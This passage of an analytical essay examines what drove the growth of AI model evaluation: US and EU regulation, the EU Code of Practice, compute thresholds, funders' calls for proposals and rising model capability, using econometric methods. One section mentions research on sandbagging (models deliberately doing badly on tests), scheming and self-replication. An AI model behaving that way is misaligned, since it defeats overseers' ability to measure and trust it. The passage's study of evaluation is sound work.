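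The resulting framework is difficult to study. The White House finalised it on 3 August 2026 but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date for companies, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The document was still unpublished the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

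In late September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They promised to work with independent auditors to check whether their systems behave as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The centre changed its name again that autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) had reported a directive to replace the term "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch.

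The White House also took more direct control of the US AI testing agency. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the United States after January 2025 as a country without regulatory pull.

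There is also no public sign that company testing fell. Anthropic and OpenAI kept publishing system cards with their major models in 2025. Google, however, published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, and xAI launched Grok 4 in July without one. These delays show weaker reporting but not necessarily less testing.

CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations doesn't show whether the rate rose or fell after the repeal either, because it covers the whole period up to May 2026. The rate rose if 10 of them took place before the repeal, but fell if 25 did. A dated list of the models evaluated, even without results, would show which happened.

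*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 post-release evaluations. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact was sparse and had declined over time, while academics and nonprofits covered bias more thoroughly. The developers interviewed said they gave such disclosures low priority unless product adoption or legal compliance depended on them. This suggests that regulation matters most for tests that customers don't ask for, but the study wasn't designed to measure the effect of the American repeal.

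The repeal also left little time to see an effect, because the EU's duties began to apply to the same companies 194 days later, on 2 August 2025. Even during those six months, developers had voluntary promises to keep and European rules to prepare for.

### Developers that signed the EU's code and those that did not

In July 2025 the EU published its Code of Practice, which gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter describes how to evaluate models with systemic risk and when to bring in outside testers. By early August, 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

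xAI accepted the chapter on testing but rejected those on transparency and copyright. It therefore belongs with the signatories in a study of evaluation, though a study of published documentation would have to treat it differently.

The Act still binds Meta, so comparing Meta with the signatories can at best measure the effect of signing, not of the law. Companies also chose whether to sign, and those with large testing teams had less to lose by signing. Difference-in-differences removes a permanent gap between careful and careless companies, but a company that was already cutting back on safety reports might have refused to sign for the same reason, and the method would not correct for that.

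The Foundation Model Transparency Index can be used to try this method. Researchers led by a team at Stanford score developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including evaluations. Among the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, the average score fell from 55 to 49. The average for all developers fell further, from 58 to 40, partly because the 2025 edition dropped some open developers and added secretive ones, including xAI, which scored 14.

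| Developer | Signed by August 2025 | 2024 score | 2025 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | No | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Amazon | Yes | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Yes | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| IBM | Yes | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Meta | No | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Yes | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Writer | Yes | 56 | 72 | +16 |

The seven signatories lost 2.4 points on average and the two non-signatories lost 19, so the estimated effect of signing is a gain of 16.6 points. Without IBM, the estimate falls to 11 points. Mistral, a European company that signed the whole code, had the largest drop of any company.

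A *permutation test* shows that this result is weak evidence that signing had an effect. We label each of the 36 possible pairs of the nine companies in turn as the non-signatories and recalculate the gap. For 8 of the 36 pairs, the gap is at least as large as the real one. If signing had no effect and the labels were random, a gap at least this large would therefore appear 22% of the time.

The index also changed some of its questions between editions, and it measures disclosure rather than testing. But even a perfect count of tests would leave too few companies to compare. With one non-signatory among ten developers, the most extreme possible result would occur by chance one time in ten.

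The carbon-market study could compare thousands of firms, but only about a dozen companies train the most advanced AI models, and most of the large Western ones signed the code. Counting models instead of companies does not fix the small sample. A developer that releases eight models in a year has one testing team and one safety policy, so the eight results largely reflect a single decision.

xAI published its model card for Grok 4 on 20 August 2025, six weeks after the launch and 18 days after the EU's duties began. The card could have been a response to European law or to the public criticism xAI had received for releasing the model without one. Telling the two apart would require internal messages or the company's correspondence with the AI Office.

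### Models near the compute thresholds

The carbon-market study used a fixed size threshold, and AI laws have similar thresholds. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California and New York apply their laws to developers of models above 10^26 operations, the threshold also used in the revoked American order.

If two models have similar abilities but only one exceeds the training compute threshold for required testing, a difference in how much they are tested could show how much testing the requirement adds. Researchers call this comparison a *regression discontinuity* design. They commonly estimate a language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters (its adjustable values) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data.

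| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

The two Llama models come from one company and differ mainly in size, but they are not an ideal pair to compare, because the duty to test one probably increases testing of the other. Meta released them together in July 2024 and described them in the same paper, and a company that has built a hacking test for its largest model can run it on a smaller one with little extra work.

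DeepSeek-V3 avoids that problem. Its training used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest Llama model, although the two performed at a broadly similar level on many benchmarks. The models therefore differ in compute but have similar ability, as the method requires, but they also come from different companies, one Chinese and one American.

Most developers keep their training compute secret, and the transparency index lists it among the subjects they disclose least about. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more. At a factor of two, the true figure behind an estimate of 8 × 10^24 could be anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25, so the analyst can't tell whether the duty applied to the model. Such errors put some models in the wrong group, which makes the law's effect look smaller.

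Developers can also choose which side of the limit to be on. Most of Europe's boilers were in place before the carbon market existed, whereas a company planning a model knows the limit and could stop training just below it. An unusual number of models slightly under 10^25 would suggest that developers are doing this. The leading companies are less likely to, because they would lose too much by keeping a flagship model below the limit. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it.

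The limit of 10^26 allows another comparison from January 2026, when California's law took effect. Models between the two limits fall only under the EU's evaluation duty, while larger ones may also bring their developers under California's rules. But those rules apply to a company's safety planning as a whole, so they can affect its smaller models too. The American framework of August 2026 is even harder to use for this kind of comparison because its coverage depends on a classified score.

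## Using the history of funders' calls for proposals

Requests for proposals (RFPs) are the clearest public evidence of funders' preferences. In an RFP, a grant-maker names a subject, sets money aside for it and invites applications. Each RFP includes a date, a written case for the work and usually a sum. RFPs don't show what the applicants would have done without them, but economists have found ways to estimate that in medical research.

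### What it costs to move a scientist

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change subject. The NIH runs open competitions in which scientists propose their own subjects, but it also issues one-off calls on narrow topics. According to Myers's summary, LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), roughly $2 million to $3 million is set aside for each call.

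Myers matched about 140,000 scientists with the calls to form 20.2 million pairs. For each pair he recorded whether the scientist applied, how much money the call offered, and how closely the scientist's earlier papers matched the call's objectives. An algorithm scored the match by counting shared terms, with extra weight for rare ones. He also estimated how many rivals each scientist would expect, because larger awards attract more competitors, and ignoring this would make money seem less attractive to scientists than it is.

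Scientists applied in only about 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs. In one version of the regression, a match one standard deviation closer to a scientist's earlier work raised that figure by 17.5, whereas one standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1. (A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average.)

Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of the working paper, in which Myers estimated that it would take four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation. In Myers's example of this small move, a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys would need the fourfold increase to work next on a vaccine for a monkey immunodeficiency virus. A dengue vaccine would be closer to the earlier work.

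Calls therefore attract mainly people already close to the subject. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity was roughly 100 times larger than the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers also found that calls drew scientists who were more productive. An analyst who simply counted the papers from funded projects would credit the call with work those people would have produced anyway.

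Myers's price probably doesn't carry over to AI. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while someone who studies language models can start testing them on the computers they already use. At Myers's price, $25 million would pay for only 25 years of one scientist's redirected work. AI researchers are probably cheaper to redirect, but nobody has estimated by how much.

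### The calls in date order

| Date | Call | Sum | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI Safety Fund, set up by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with several donors | Over $10 million at launch | Safety research has to keep up with advances in capability |
| 10 November 2023 | Open Philanthropy, benchmarks for AI agents | $25 million by July 2024 | Rapid progress, and disagreement about what comes next |
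| 10 November 2023 | Open Philanthropy, studies of real-world impact | $2 million by May 2024 | No expert consensus on what models will be able to do |
| May 2024 | UK AISI, grants for "systemic" safety | £8.5 million | Society needs protection as AI spreads |
| July 2024 | Anthropic, tests by outside organisations | Not disclosed | Demand for good evaluations exceeds supply |
| Early 2025 | Open Philanthropy, capability evaluations | $0.2–5 million per grant | Disagreement about AI progress, and governance that needs tests |
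| Early 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, safety science | $10 million | The science behind safety tests is weak |
| 2025 | EU AI Office, a tender for technical help | €9.08 million | The office has to enforce the AI Act |

The table mixes several kinds of decision. The EU tender buys tests for a regulator, so it counts as regulatory pull. The companies behind the AI Safety Fund described it as part of keeping their July 2023 promise to the White House to help outsiders find weaknesses in their models. Although the fund looks like philanthropy, any grants the companies would not have made without that promise also count as regulatory pull.

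Much of the British money paid for research on how AI affects society, which counts as evaluation only under a wide definition. UK AISI also ran a separate call for tests of extreme risks, which had closed by early 2025. Unlike the institute's open grants, that call should be counted under regulation.

Open Philanthropy's two evaluation calls are the best documented. In the benchmark call, Open Philanthropy offered grants of $0.3 million to $3 million for tests of AI agents, models connected to software that lets them act on a computer. It wanted the hardest tasks to take a typical human expert at least a few hours. By early 2025, it was asking for tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or more.

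The funder had raised its standard for the work it would fund because models had improved. It pointed out that the best models scored below 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when the benchmark came out, and that OpenAI's o3 had since scored 25%. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the top score had risen from 56% to 87.7%.

Open Philanthropy's benchmark call also excluded tests of whether models refuse harmful requests when users try to get round their safeguards, so growth in those tests can serve as a placebo outcome. If the call had driven most of the growth in evaluation, that kind of testing should have lagged behind. But in the count of conference papers, those on red teaming, many of which study attempts to get round safeguards, outnumber those on dangerous capabilities by about five to one. The comparison is rough, because the same count puts many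 agent benchmarks under general capabilities. Still, much of the growth was in work that the call excluded.

### Coding the reasons in a call

Coding means sorting a text's contents into fixed categories so that different readers can compare many texts. For a call, it makes sense to record every reason given, which one comes first, and whether each is an argument for testing in general or for testing over other research. Only an argument for testing over other research is good evidence of what the funder prefers. Two people should code every text separately and report how often they disagreed.

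Open Philanthropy issued several texts about its 2023 calls within three weeks, and they code differently.

| Text | Opening reason | Mention of policy or regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 10 November 2023 | Rapid progress in models like GPT-4 | None |
| Full text of the benchmark call | Rapid progress in models like GPT-4 | Towards the end of the section on motivation |
| Full text of the impacts call | No expert consensus on future abilities | In the first paragraph |
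| Slides for a webinar, 29 November 2023 | Disagreement about real-world impact | On the next slide |
| Evaluation call, early 2025 | Disagreement about future abilities | In the second paragraph |

Three documents about the same funding decision give different reasons for it because they differ in audience and length. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announces both calls without mentioning regulation. The webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, give as a motivation that "much regulatory (and self-regulatory) decision-making rests on capability evaluations". Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for studies of impact includes the right approach to policy and safety in its opening argument. An analyst who read only Cotra's post would therefore code capability as the sole outside cause.

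The text of a call can also change after launch. The current page for the benchmark call mentions HarmBench, which came out in February 2024, and uses the name METR, which ARC Evals adopted in December 2023. Anyone who relies on that page, rather than a copy archived at the November 2023 launch, will attribute later ideas to the original decision.

Even if the reasons given in a call are coded accurately, they are weak evidence of why the funder acted. Funders write calls to attract applicants and to justify spending, and "governments will need these tests" is a good argument for both purposes even if it didn't influence the decision to fund. The argument also leaves out why the funder chose evaluation over the alternatives. The benchmark call includes no comparison with alternatives such as interpretability research, although the funder must have made some such comparison when it set its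 budget.

The text of a call may also not show why the funder issued it. NIH staff told Myers that their calls came partly from political pressure and partly from their own wish to fill gaps in what the NIH was funding. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for research on the virus. The NIH then invited work on a Zika vaccine within a call for countermeasures against a range of pathogens. Someone who read only the text might well take the whole call for a scientific decision.

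In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, many researchers described tailoring their ideas, topics and methods to what they thought would get funded. If a funder's call mentions regulation, applications will mention it too, and perhaps so will the resulting papers. Twenty papers that cite the needs of regulators may therefore be repeating one funder's argument, so an analyst should not count them as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

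### The announcement came after the decision

Open Philanthropy announced its calls for proposals on 10 November 2023, 11 days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Despite the timing, the order is unlikely to have prompted the calls, because the work behind them was too extensive to be done in 11 days.

Open Philanthropy had worried that better benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Cotra had surveyed about 30 AI safety researchers on that risk, and the funder concluded that the benefits outweighed it. It also thanked 13 outsiders for comments on an earlier draft of the benchmark call. Staff must have drafted the call and consulted dozens of people before announcing it, so they almost certainly decided to explore the idea before the order.

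This rules out the order as the origin of the call, but regulation could still have prompted it. By November, the White House commitments were almost four months old and the British government had been planning its summit since June. Either could have persuaded the funder that governments would soon need better tests. Checking this would require knowing when the first internal proposal was written and whether its author mentioned either event.

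A simple comparison of funding before and after the order can be misleading. The companies announced the AI Safety Fund on 25 October 2023, five days before the order, so this comparison would class it as independent of regulation, even though the companies tied it to the promises they made in July.

Each grant has at least three dates: when the funder decided on it, paid it and published it. A public database may give only the publication date or an approximate month. For grants made in 2023, a delay of a few months can make a grant that was decided before a policy appear to come after it.

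### The grant analysis of October 2024

A call for proposals shows what a funder wanted to fund. An analyst needs the funder's other grants to see what it gave up to do so. In October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* tried to show how Open Philanthropy had divided its grants. It took the funder's list of grants on risks from advanced AI, excluded those for policy work, and sorted the rest by subject, mostly using the grants' titles.

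The list showed $28 million for technical safety research in 2024, of which about $19 million (68%) went to evaluations and benchmarks. Most of those grants were related to the benchmark call. Funding for all other technical safety work had dropped sharply.

| Year | Technical safety grants other than evaluation |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

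This is the most direct evidence available for funder preference, because it shows one large donor's money moving towards evaluation while the rest of its portfolio shrank. But evaluation's 68% share is due as much to the fall in other grants as to the growth in evaluation. The $19 million scales up to about $23 million for a full year, which would have been only about a third of the total if other grants had stayed at their 2023 level.

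A switch to evaluation also cannot explain most of the fall in funding for other technical work. Even if the entire $25 million from the benchmark call had gone to that work in 2024 instead, it would have received about $36 million, 42% less than in 2022. Something else must explain the rest of the fall, such as unusually large grants in 2022, a shortage of staff to assess proposals, or a change of strategy.

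In the comments, an Open Philanthropy staff member agreed with most of the analysis and confirmed that many of the past year's technical grants had come through the benchmark call. The staff member also pointed out that two months of the year remained and that some approved grants were not yet on the website, so the $28 million was a modest underestimate and not directly comparable with earlier years.

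That objection casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the trend. Other technical grants would have had to total about $33 million more than projected to match 2023, and a modest underestimate could not explain a gap that large. Another commenter noted that the analysis left out the funder's substantial spending on training and recruitment in technical safety, which comes from a separate budget.

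The staff member also disputed the analyst's claim that few of the grants aimed directly at making AI systems safe, replying that evaluations can show people what a model can do and how fast it is improving, and so make them more willing to pay for safeguards. This is a real statement of preference, because it explains why a funder might choose tests over research on the safeguards themselves, but the staff member wrote it after the grants, in answer to criticism.

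The funder's preference for evaluation may not have lasted. In February 2025 it opened another call, worth about $40 million, for technical safety research on many subjects, most of them outside evaluation. Anyone looking only at the 2024 figures would think the preference was more settled than it was.

### Who moved first

If a funder caused a line of research, the research should have begun or sped up after the funder showed interest. In the benchmark call, Open Philanthropy named several projects as examples of what it would consider, including Mind2Web, WebArena and MLAgentBench. Academic teams had released all three earlier in 2023. So researchers were already building tests for agents when Open Philanthropy asked for harder and more realistic ones.

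In government testing, by contrast, the funder paid for the tests before governments used them. Open Philanthropy reports that the British and American institutes used benchmarks from its first call, including Cybench, when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Some of what looks like state evaluation in late 2024 therefore relied on a donor's earlier choice of what to fund.

Even with this timing, both institutes might have built or bought similar tests themselves. A funder that is good at predicting what others will soon want will often act first without changing much. The funder and the testers may also have come to favour evaluation together, because people in a small field share ideas long before anyone publishes them. Open Philanthropy disclosed in the call that Cotra, who led it, is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation in which METR began.

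### How many applicants were already doing the work

Myers's results suggest that most applicants to a call are already close to its subject. Several successful applicants in *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* felt that they had even finished much of the research before they applied, because reviewers wanted so much preliminary evidence. One said that "you practically have to have half the grant done" first.

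Suppose a call for proposals pays for 20 benchmarks, and 12 of the teams had started theirs before the call. If all 12 would have finished anyway, the call added eight benchmarks. If six of them would have run out of money without it, the call added 14. The funder's report would list 20 in either case.

For the benchmark call, someone could look up each recipient in the grants database, read what they published in the two years before November 2023, and sort them into three groups: those who had already released an agent benchmark, those who had worked on other tests of language models, and those new to evaluation. A high proportion of newcomers would be good evidence that the money drew people into evaluation, while a low proportion would suggest that it mainly helped existing evaluators do larger or faster projects, which may still be worth $25 million.

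### How rejected applicants fared

Rejected applicants are the closest thing to a comparison group, because they also wanted to do the work. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) covers 21 calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018. The calls drew 1,234 applications, of which 152 won funding.

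They used software to score how closely each scientist's papers resembled the text of the call, from five years before the call to five years after. Then they matched applicants with similar Swedish scientists who had not applied and compared how the two groups' scores changed. This is another use of the difference-in-differences method.

| Comparison | Extra movement towards the call's topic, in standard deviations |
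|---|---|
| All applicants and non-applicants | 0.123 |
| Rejected applicants and non-applicants | 0.116 |
| Winners and rejected applicants | −0.016 (not statistically significant) |

Applicants shifted their research towards the call's topic, but those who won funding shifted no more than those who didn't. Mancuso and Broström had expected the funding to increase the shift. They suggest that preparing an application gives people new ideas and contacts, and that some unsuccessful applicants then pursue the project with other money or in a reduced form.

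Another possible explanation is that scientists who already planned to move into the subject were more likely to apply. The matching accounted for how similar their work was to the call in each of the previous five years, but not for their plans. The data therefore don't show whether the applicants would have moved anyway, in which case the calls redirected nobody, or whether writing the application led them to move. In the second case, the calls worked, though the grants themselves added nothing to the shift.

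Other evidence suggests that rejected applicants often continue their research anyway. Winning an NIH grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, a 7% increase, as one would expect if rejected scientists turned to other funders. AI evaluation had fewer alternative funders in 2023, so a rejection may have been more likely to stop a project.

This test would require Open Philanthropy to share its list of rejected applicants, or an outside researcher to survey them. Suppose 27 of 30 winners finished a benchmark, as did 40 of 100 rejected applicants. At the rejected applicants' rate of 40%, the winners would have finished 12 benchmarks without the money, so the grants added 15. That estimate is probably too high, because the funder presumably chose the most capable teams. Comparing the weakest winners with the strongest rejected applicants would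 reduce the bias but leave very few cases.

This comparison can't detect any effect the announcement had on both groups. A large donor's public call is a sign to the whole field that evaluation is worth working on, and people who were rejected or never applied may have acted on it.

### What happened after a call closed

If researchers took up a subject only for the money, they should leave it when the money stops. Myers found some evidence of this at the NIH. According to Mancuso and Broström, he found that researchers' work at first became more similar to the call, but that this effect faded within a few years of the award. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, says an early version of the study showed that many researchers went back to their main interests.

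Open Philanthropy closed the benchmark call on 26 July 2024 and opened the evaluation call about six months later. That gap is not a very useful natural experiment, because grants ran for six months to two years and many teams were still spending money from the first call when the second one opened. The NeurIPS benchmarks track shrank relative to the main track in 2025, but this can't be a sign of funding ending either, since recipients of two-year grants from 2024 were still being paid.

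The end of each grant is the better date to study. The last grants under the benchmark call should run out around the end of 2026, so the relevant papers will mostly appear in 2027. An analyst could then compare what recipients published in the year after their grants ended with what they published before November 2023. If recipients are still building tests with money from companies, governments or ordinary research budgets, the funder started work that no longer depends on its money. The analyst would have to leave out recipients who won a second grant from the same funder, because their funding never stopped.

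The number of tests run may not follow the number built, because governments and developers can go on using a benchmark for years after its authors have moved to another subject. A donor's departure would then first cause a shortage of new and harder tests, while the total amount of testing held steady.

### Acknowledgements as a rough bound

Researchers usually thank their funders at the end of a paper. The project that classified conference papers searched these acknowledgements in its 2,328 safety papers and found Open Philanthropy in 120, or 5%. The next most frequently credited charity, the Long-Term Future Fund, appeared in 10.

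Open Philanthropy caused about 5% of the safety papers at these conferences if none of the 120 papers would have existed without its money and the search found every paper it paid for. The share could be much higher for evaluation, which received most of Open Philanthropy's technical safety money in 2024. If all 120 papers were among the 341 on dangerous capabilities and red teaming, they would make up 35% of that group. If they were spread evenly over all safety subjects, the funding would have caused only about 18 of the 341, or 5%.

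The same project checked safety papers for any link to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a link in 5 of 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text it could retrieve. Papers with a link rose by 145 and papers without one by 800, so 85% of the growth came from researchers with no detected connection to the organised safety field. The other 15% overstates philanthropy's share, because the list includes companies such as Google DeepMind.

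These figures count against the idea that a few donors paid for most of the growth in safety papers. They are weaker evidence about testing, because METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations publish much of their work outside conferences and depended on donors far more than universities did. The search also covered only the first page and the start of the acknowledgements, and by the project's own estimate, it missed about 10% of affiliations.

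Acknowledgements in papers can understate a funder's influence. A donor may pay for the course that brought a student into the field, or for the benchmark that 50 other teams later use, without being credited in any of their papers. Acknowledgements are just as likely to overstate a funder's influence, because authors thank a funder for a small contribution in the same words as for a large one, and some would have found the money elsewhere.

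A researcher could use the project's published data to narrow the range of 5% to 35% for evaluation papers. They would only need to count how many of the 341 papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, and how many of those came from teams that had published no evaluation work before their grant.

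## Separating the effect of more capable models

Acknowledgements can show which evaluation papers a donor helped pay for, but not why researchers wrote the others. More capable models are the obvious explanation, but also the hardest to test, because better models reached most researchers at about the same time. There is therefore no comparison group limited to the models of 2022.

Economists had a similar dispute over whether companies invent what buyers want or what new science and technology make possible. By the 1970s, several studies of individual firms had concluded that demand mattered most. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed those studies and found their idea of demand too vague to support the conclusion. Every successful invention meets some need, so anyone who counts all needs as demand will find demand behind every success.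 People needed antibiotics for centuries before anyone could make them. To show that demand explains when an invention appeared, researchers must measure a change in demand that came before it, using evidence other than the invention itself.

Their criticism didn't prove that technical opportunity mattered more. Fourteen years later, *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) still found the evidence inconclusive.

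The fact that a regulator uses a test doesn't show that demand from regulators led to its creation. A budget, legal text or contract from before work on the test began would be better evidence. The claim that more capable models led to a test also needs separate evidence, because a new test of biological knowledge doesn't prove that models had become better at biology.

### How better models create testing work

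As models improve, old tests become too easy and researchers replace them with harder ones. Grey and Segerie describe this in computer vision, where researchers introduced a set of 70,000 handwritten digits in 1998 and moved on to colour photographs in 2009, once programs could read the digits well. The cycle was much shorter for language tests. GLUE and SWAG, both from 2018, had harder successors by 2019.

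Some tests make sense only once models have a certain ability. For example, nobody needed to test the chatbots of 2019 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists nine papers on sandbagging, seven on scheming and three on self-replication.

Tests of better models also cost more to build and run. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that this horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the tasks needed to measure the best model become about eight times longer each year, as does the work of the people who attempt them for comparison. Spending on evaluation could therefore rise steeply even if the number of tests stayed the same. Running the tests can also be expensive.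 *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI.

More releases also lead to more testing, though the number of releases depends on investment and competition as well as capability. More capable models can also increase the amount of testing the law requires, even if the law doesn't change. Eriksson and colleagues note that benchmarks will help decide which general-purpose models have systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. As models improve, more of them will fall into this category, and the Act requires each of those to be evaluated. Under the counterfactual definitions used here, both the law and capability caused those tests.

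Customers who rely on AI agents may also pay for assurance that the agents are safe. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, the project that compiled the records of $763.6 million in grants, separately lists $268.5 million that investors put into five safety and security companies. About $50 million of that went to an interpretability company. The other $218.5 million, more than twice the $96.7 million the project records in evaluation grants, went to companies that mostly sell security. The investors evidently expected paying customers, but much of what these companies sell is protection rather than testing.

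### Three tests that stopped working

FrontierMath (2024) used unpublished problems written by mathematicians, each with less than a 1% chance of being guessed correctly. Fields medalist Terence Tao predicted that the problems would "resist AIs for several years at least", according to Grey and Segerie. OpenAI's o3 solved a quarter of them within a few months.

Epoch AI added Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problems in June and cut the set to 43.

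SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, failed for more complicated reasons. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4%, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

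Better models made the faulty checks matter, though they didn't cause them. A model that solves 30% of the 500 problems fails 350, so 82 faulty ones are at most 23% of its failures. A model that solves 80% fails only 100, and the faulty problems could account for most of those. The remaining differences between models are then a poor measure of their coding ability. Better models can therefore make a test useless well before any of them reaches 100%.

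METR's tasks became too short to measure the most capable models reliably. METR estimated a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Models with time horizons of 20 and 40 hours might therefore get similar results.

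All three cases created a need for new work, and no law had required anyone to replace a mathematics test. The cases don't show who would have paid for the replacements without donors, or how much of the growth in evaluation consists of replacements.

### Benchmarks before the 2023 policies

The years before 2023 show how much benchmark-building went on without governments asking for it. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language. To compare tests with different scoring scales, they calculated each new record's share of the total improvement on its benchmark:

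relative improvement = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first result)

If the first result is 50 and later records are 60, 85 and 90, the total improvement is 40 points, and the three records account for 25%, 62.5% and 12.5% of it.

Ott and colleagues also sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. Of these, 460 rose steadily, 241 stayed almost flat before a sudden jump, and 378 came close to their highest value early and then barely moved. The last group includes saturated benchmarks, but also some that were too hard for existing methods and some that researchers had lost interest in, so a flat curve is weak evidence that a test needs replacing.

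The rate at which researchers created language benchmarks rose sharply between 2015 and 2018, and they added many more for new kinds of task in 2018 and 2019. Scores also jumped unusually far around 2018–19. No government had asked for these benchmarks, so rapid growth in benchmarks does not require regulation.

But in 2020 researchers created fewer new language benchmarks, even though models kept improving. Most of these tested inference and reasoning, which Ott and colleagues attribute to models' growing ability in those areas. More capable models seem to have changed the subject of new benchmarks that year without increasing their number. The website that supplied the data doesn't cover every benchmark, so part of the fall may come from missing records.

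Only half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Many researchers evidently built tests that hardly anyone used, so the number of benchmarks can grow much faster than the amount of testing.

### Why adding a capability index to a regression fails

Because model capability has risen at a nearly constant rate, regressing the monthly number of evaluations on a capability index and a time trend would not cleanly separate the effect of capability from that of everything else that grew.

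Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. Epoch's published scores are 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 142.3 for o1 (December 2024), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). A straight line over time explains 98% of the variation in these scores. Four points are easy to fit closely, but any index that rises steadily is hard to distinguish from a time trend.

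Statisticians call it *collinearity*: two explanatory variables move so closely together that the data contain little information about their separate effects. The variance of the estimated effect of capability is

variance = s² / [(n − 1) · v · (1 − R²)]

Here s² is the variance of the regression's residuals, n is the number of months, v is the variance of the capability index, and R² is the share of the index's variation that time explains. If R² is 0.98, then 1 − R² is 0.02, and the variance of the estimated effect is 50 times as large as it would be if the index were unrelated to time. The standard error is the square root of that variance, so it is about seven times as large.

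Suppose each point on the index adds 0.5 evaluations a month, and the standard error would be 0.1 without collinearity. The 95% range would then run from about 0.3 to 0.7. If collinearity raises the standard error to 0.7, the range runs from about −0.9 to 1.9, and the analyst can't tell whether better models increase testing or reduce it. Recovering the lost precision would take 50 times as much data, or 250 years of monthly figures instead of five.

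Leaving out the time trend makes the standard error smaller, but the estimate for capability then includes the effects of everything else that grew over the same years, such as the number of AI researchers.

Adding laws to the regression makes the comparison unfair to capability, because a sudden step is easier to tell apart from a time trend than a steady rise is. In a series from January 2021 to December 2025, a linear time trend explains about 74% of the variation in a variable that switches from 0 to 1 in November 2023, just after the American executive order. Including the trend therefore only doubles that variable's standard error. The law could come out as statistically significant and capability as insignificant even if capability mattered more.

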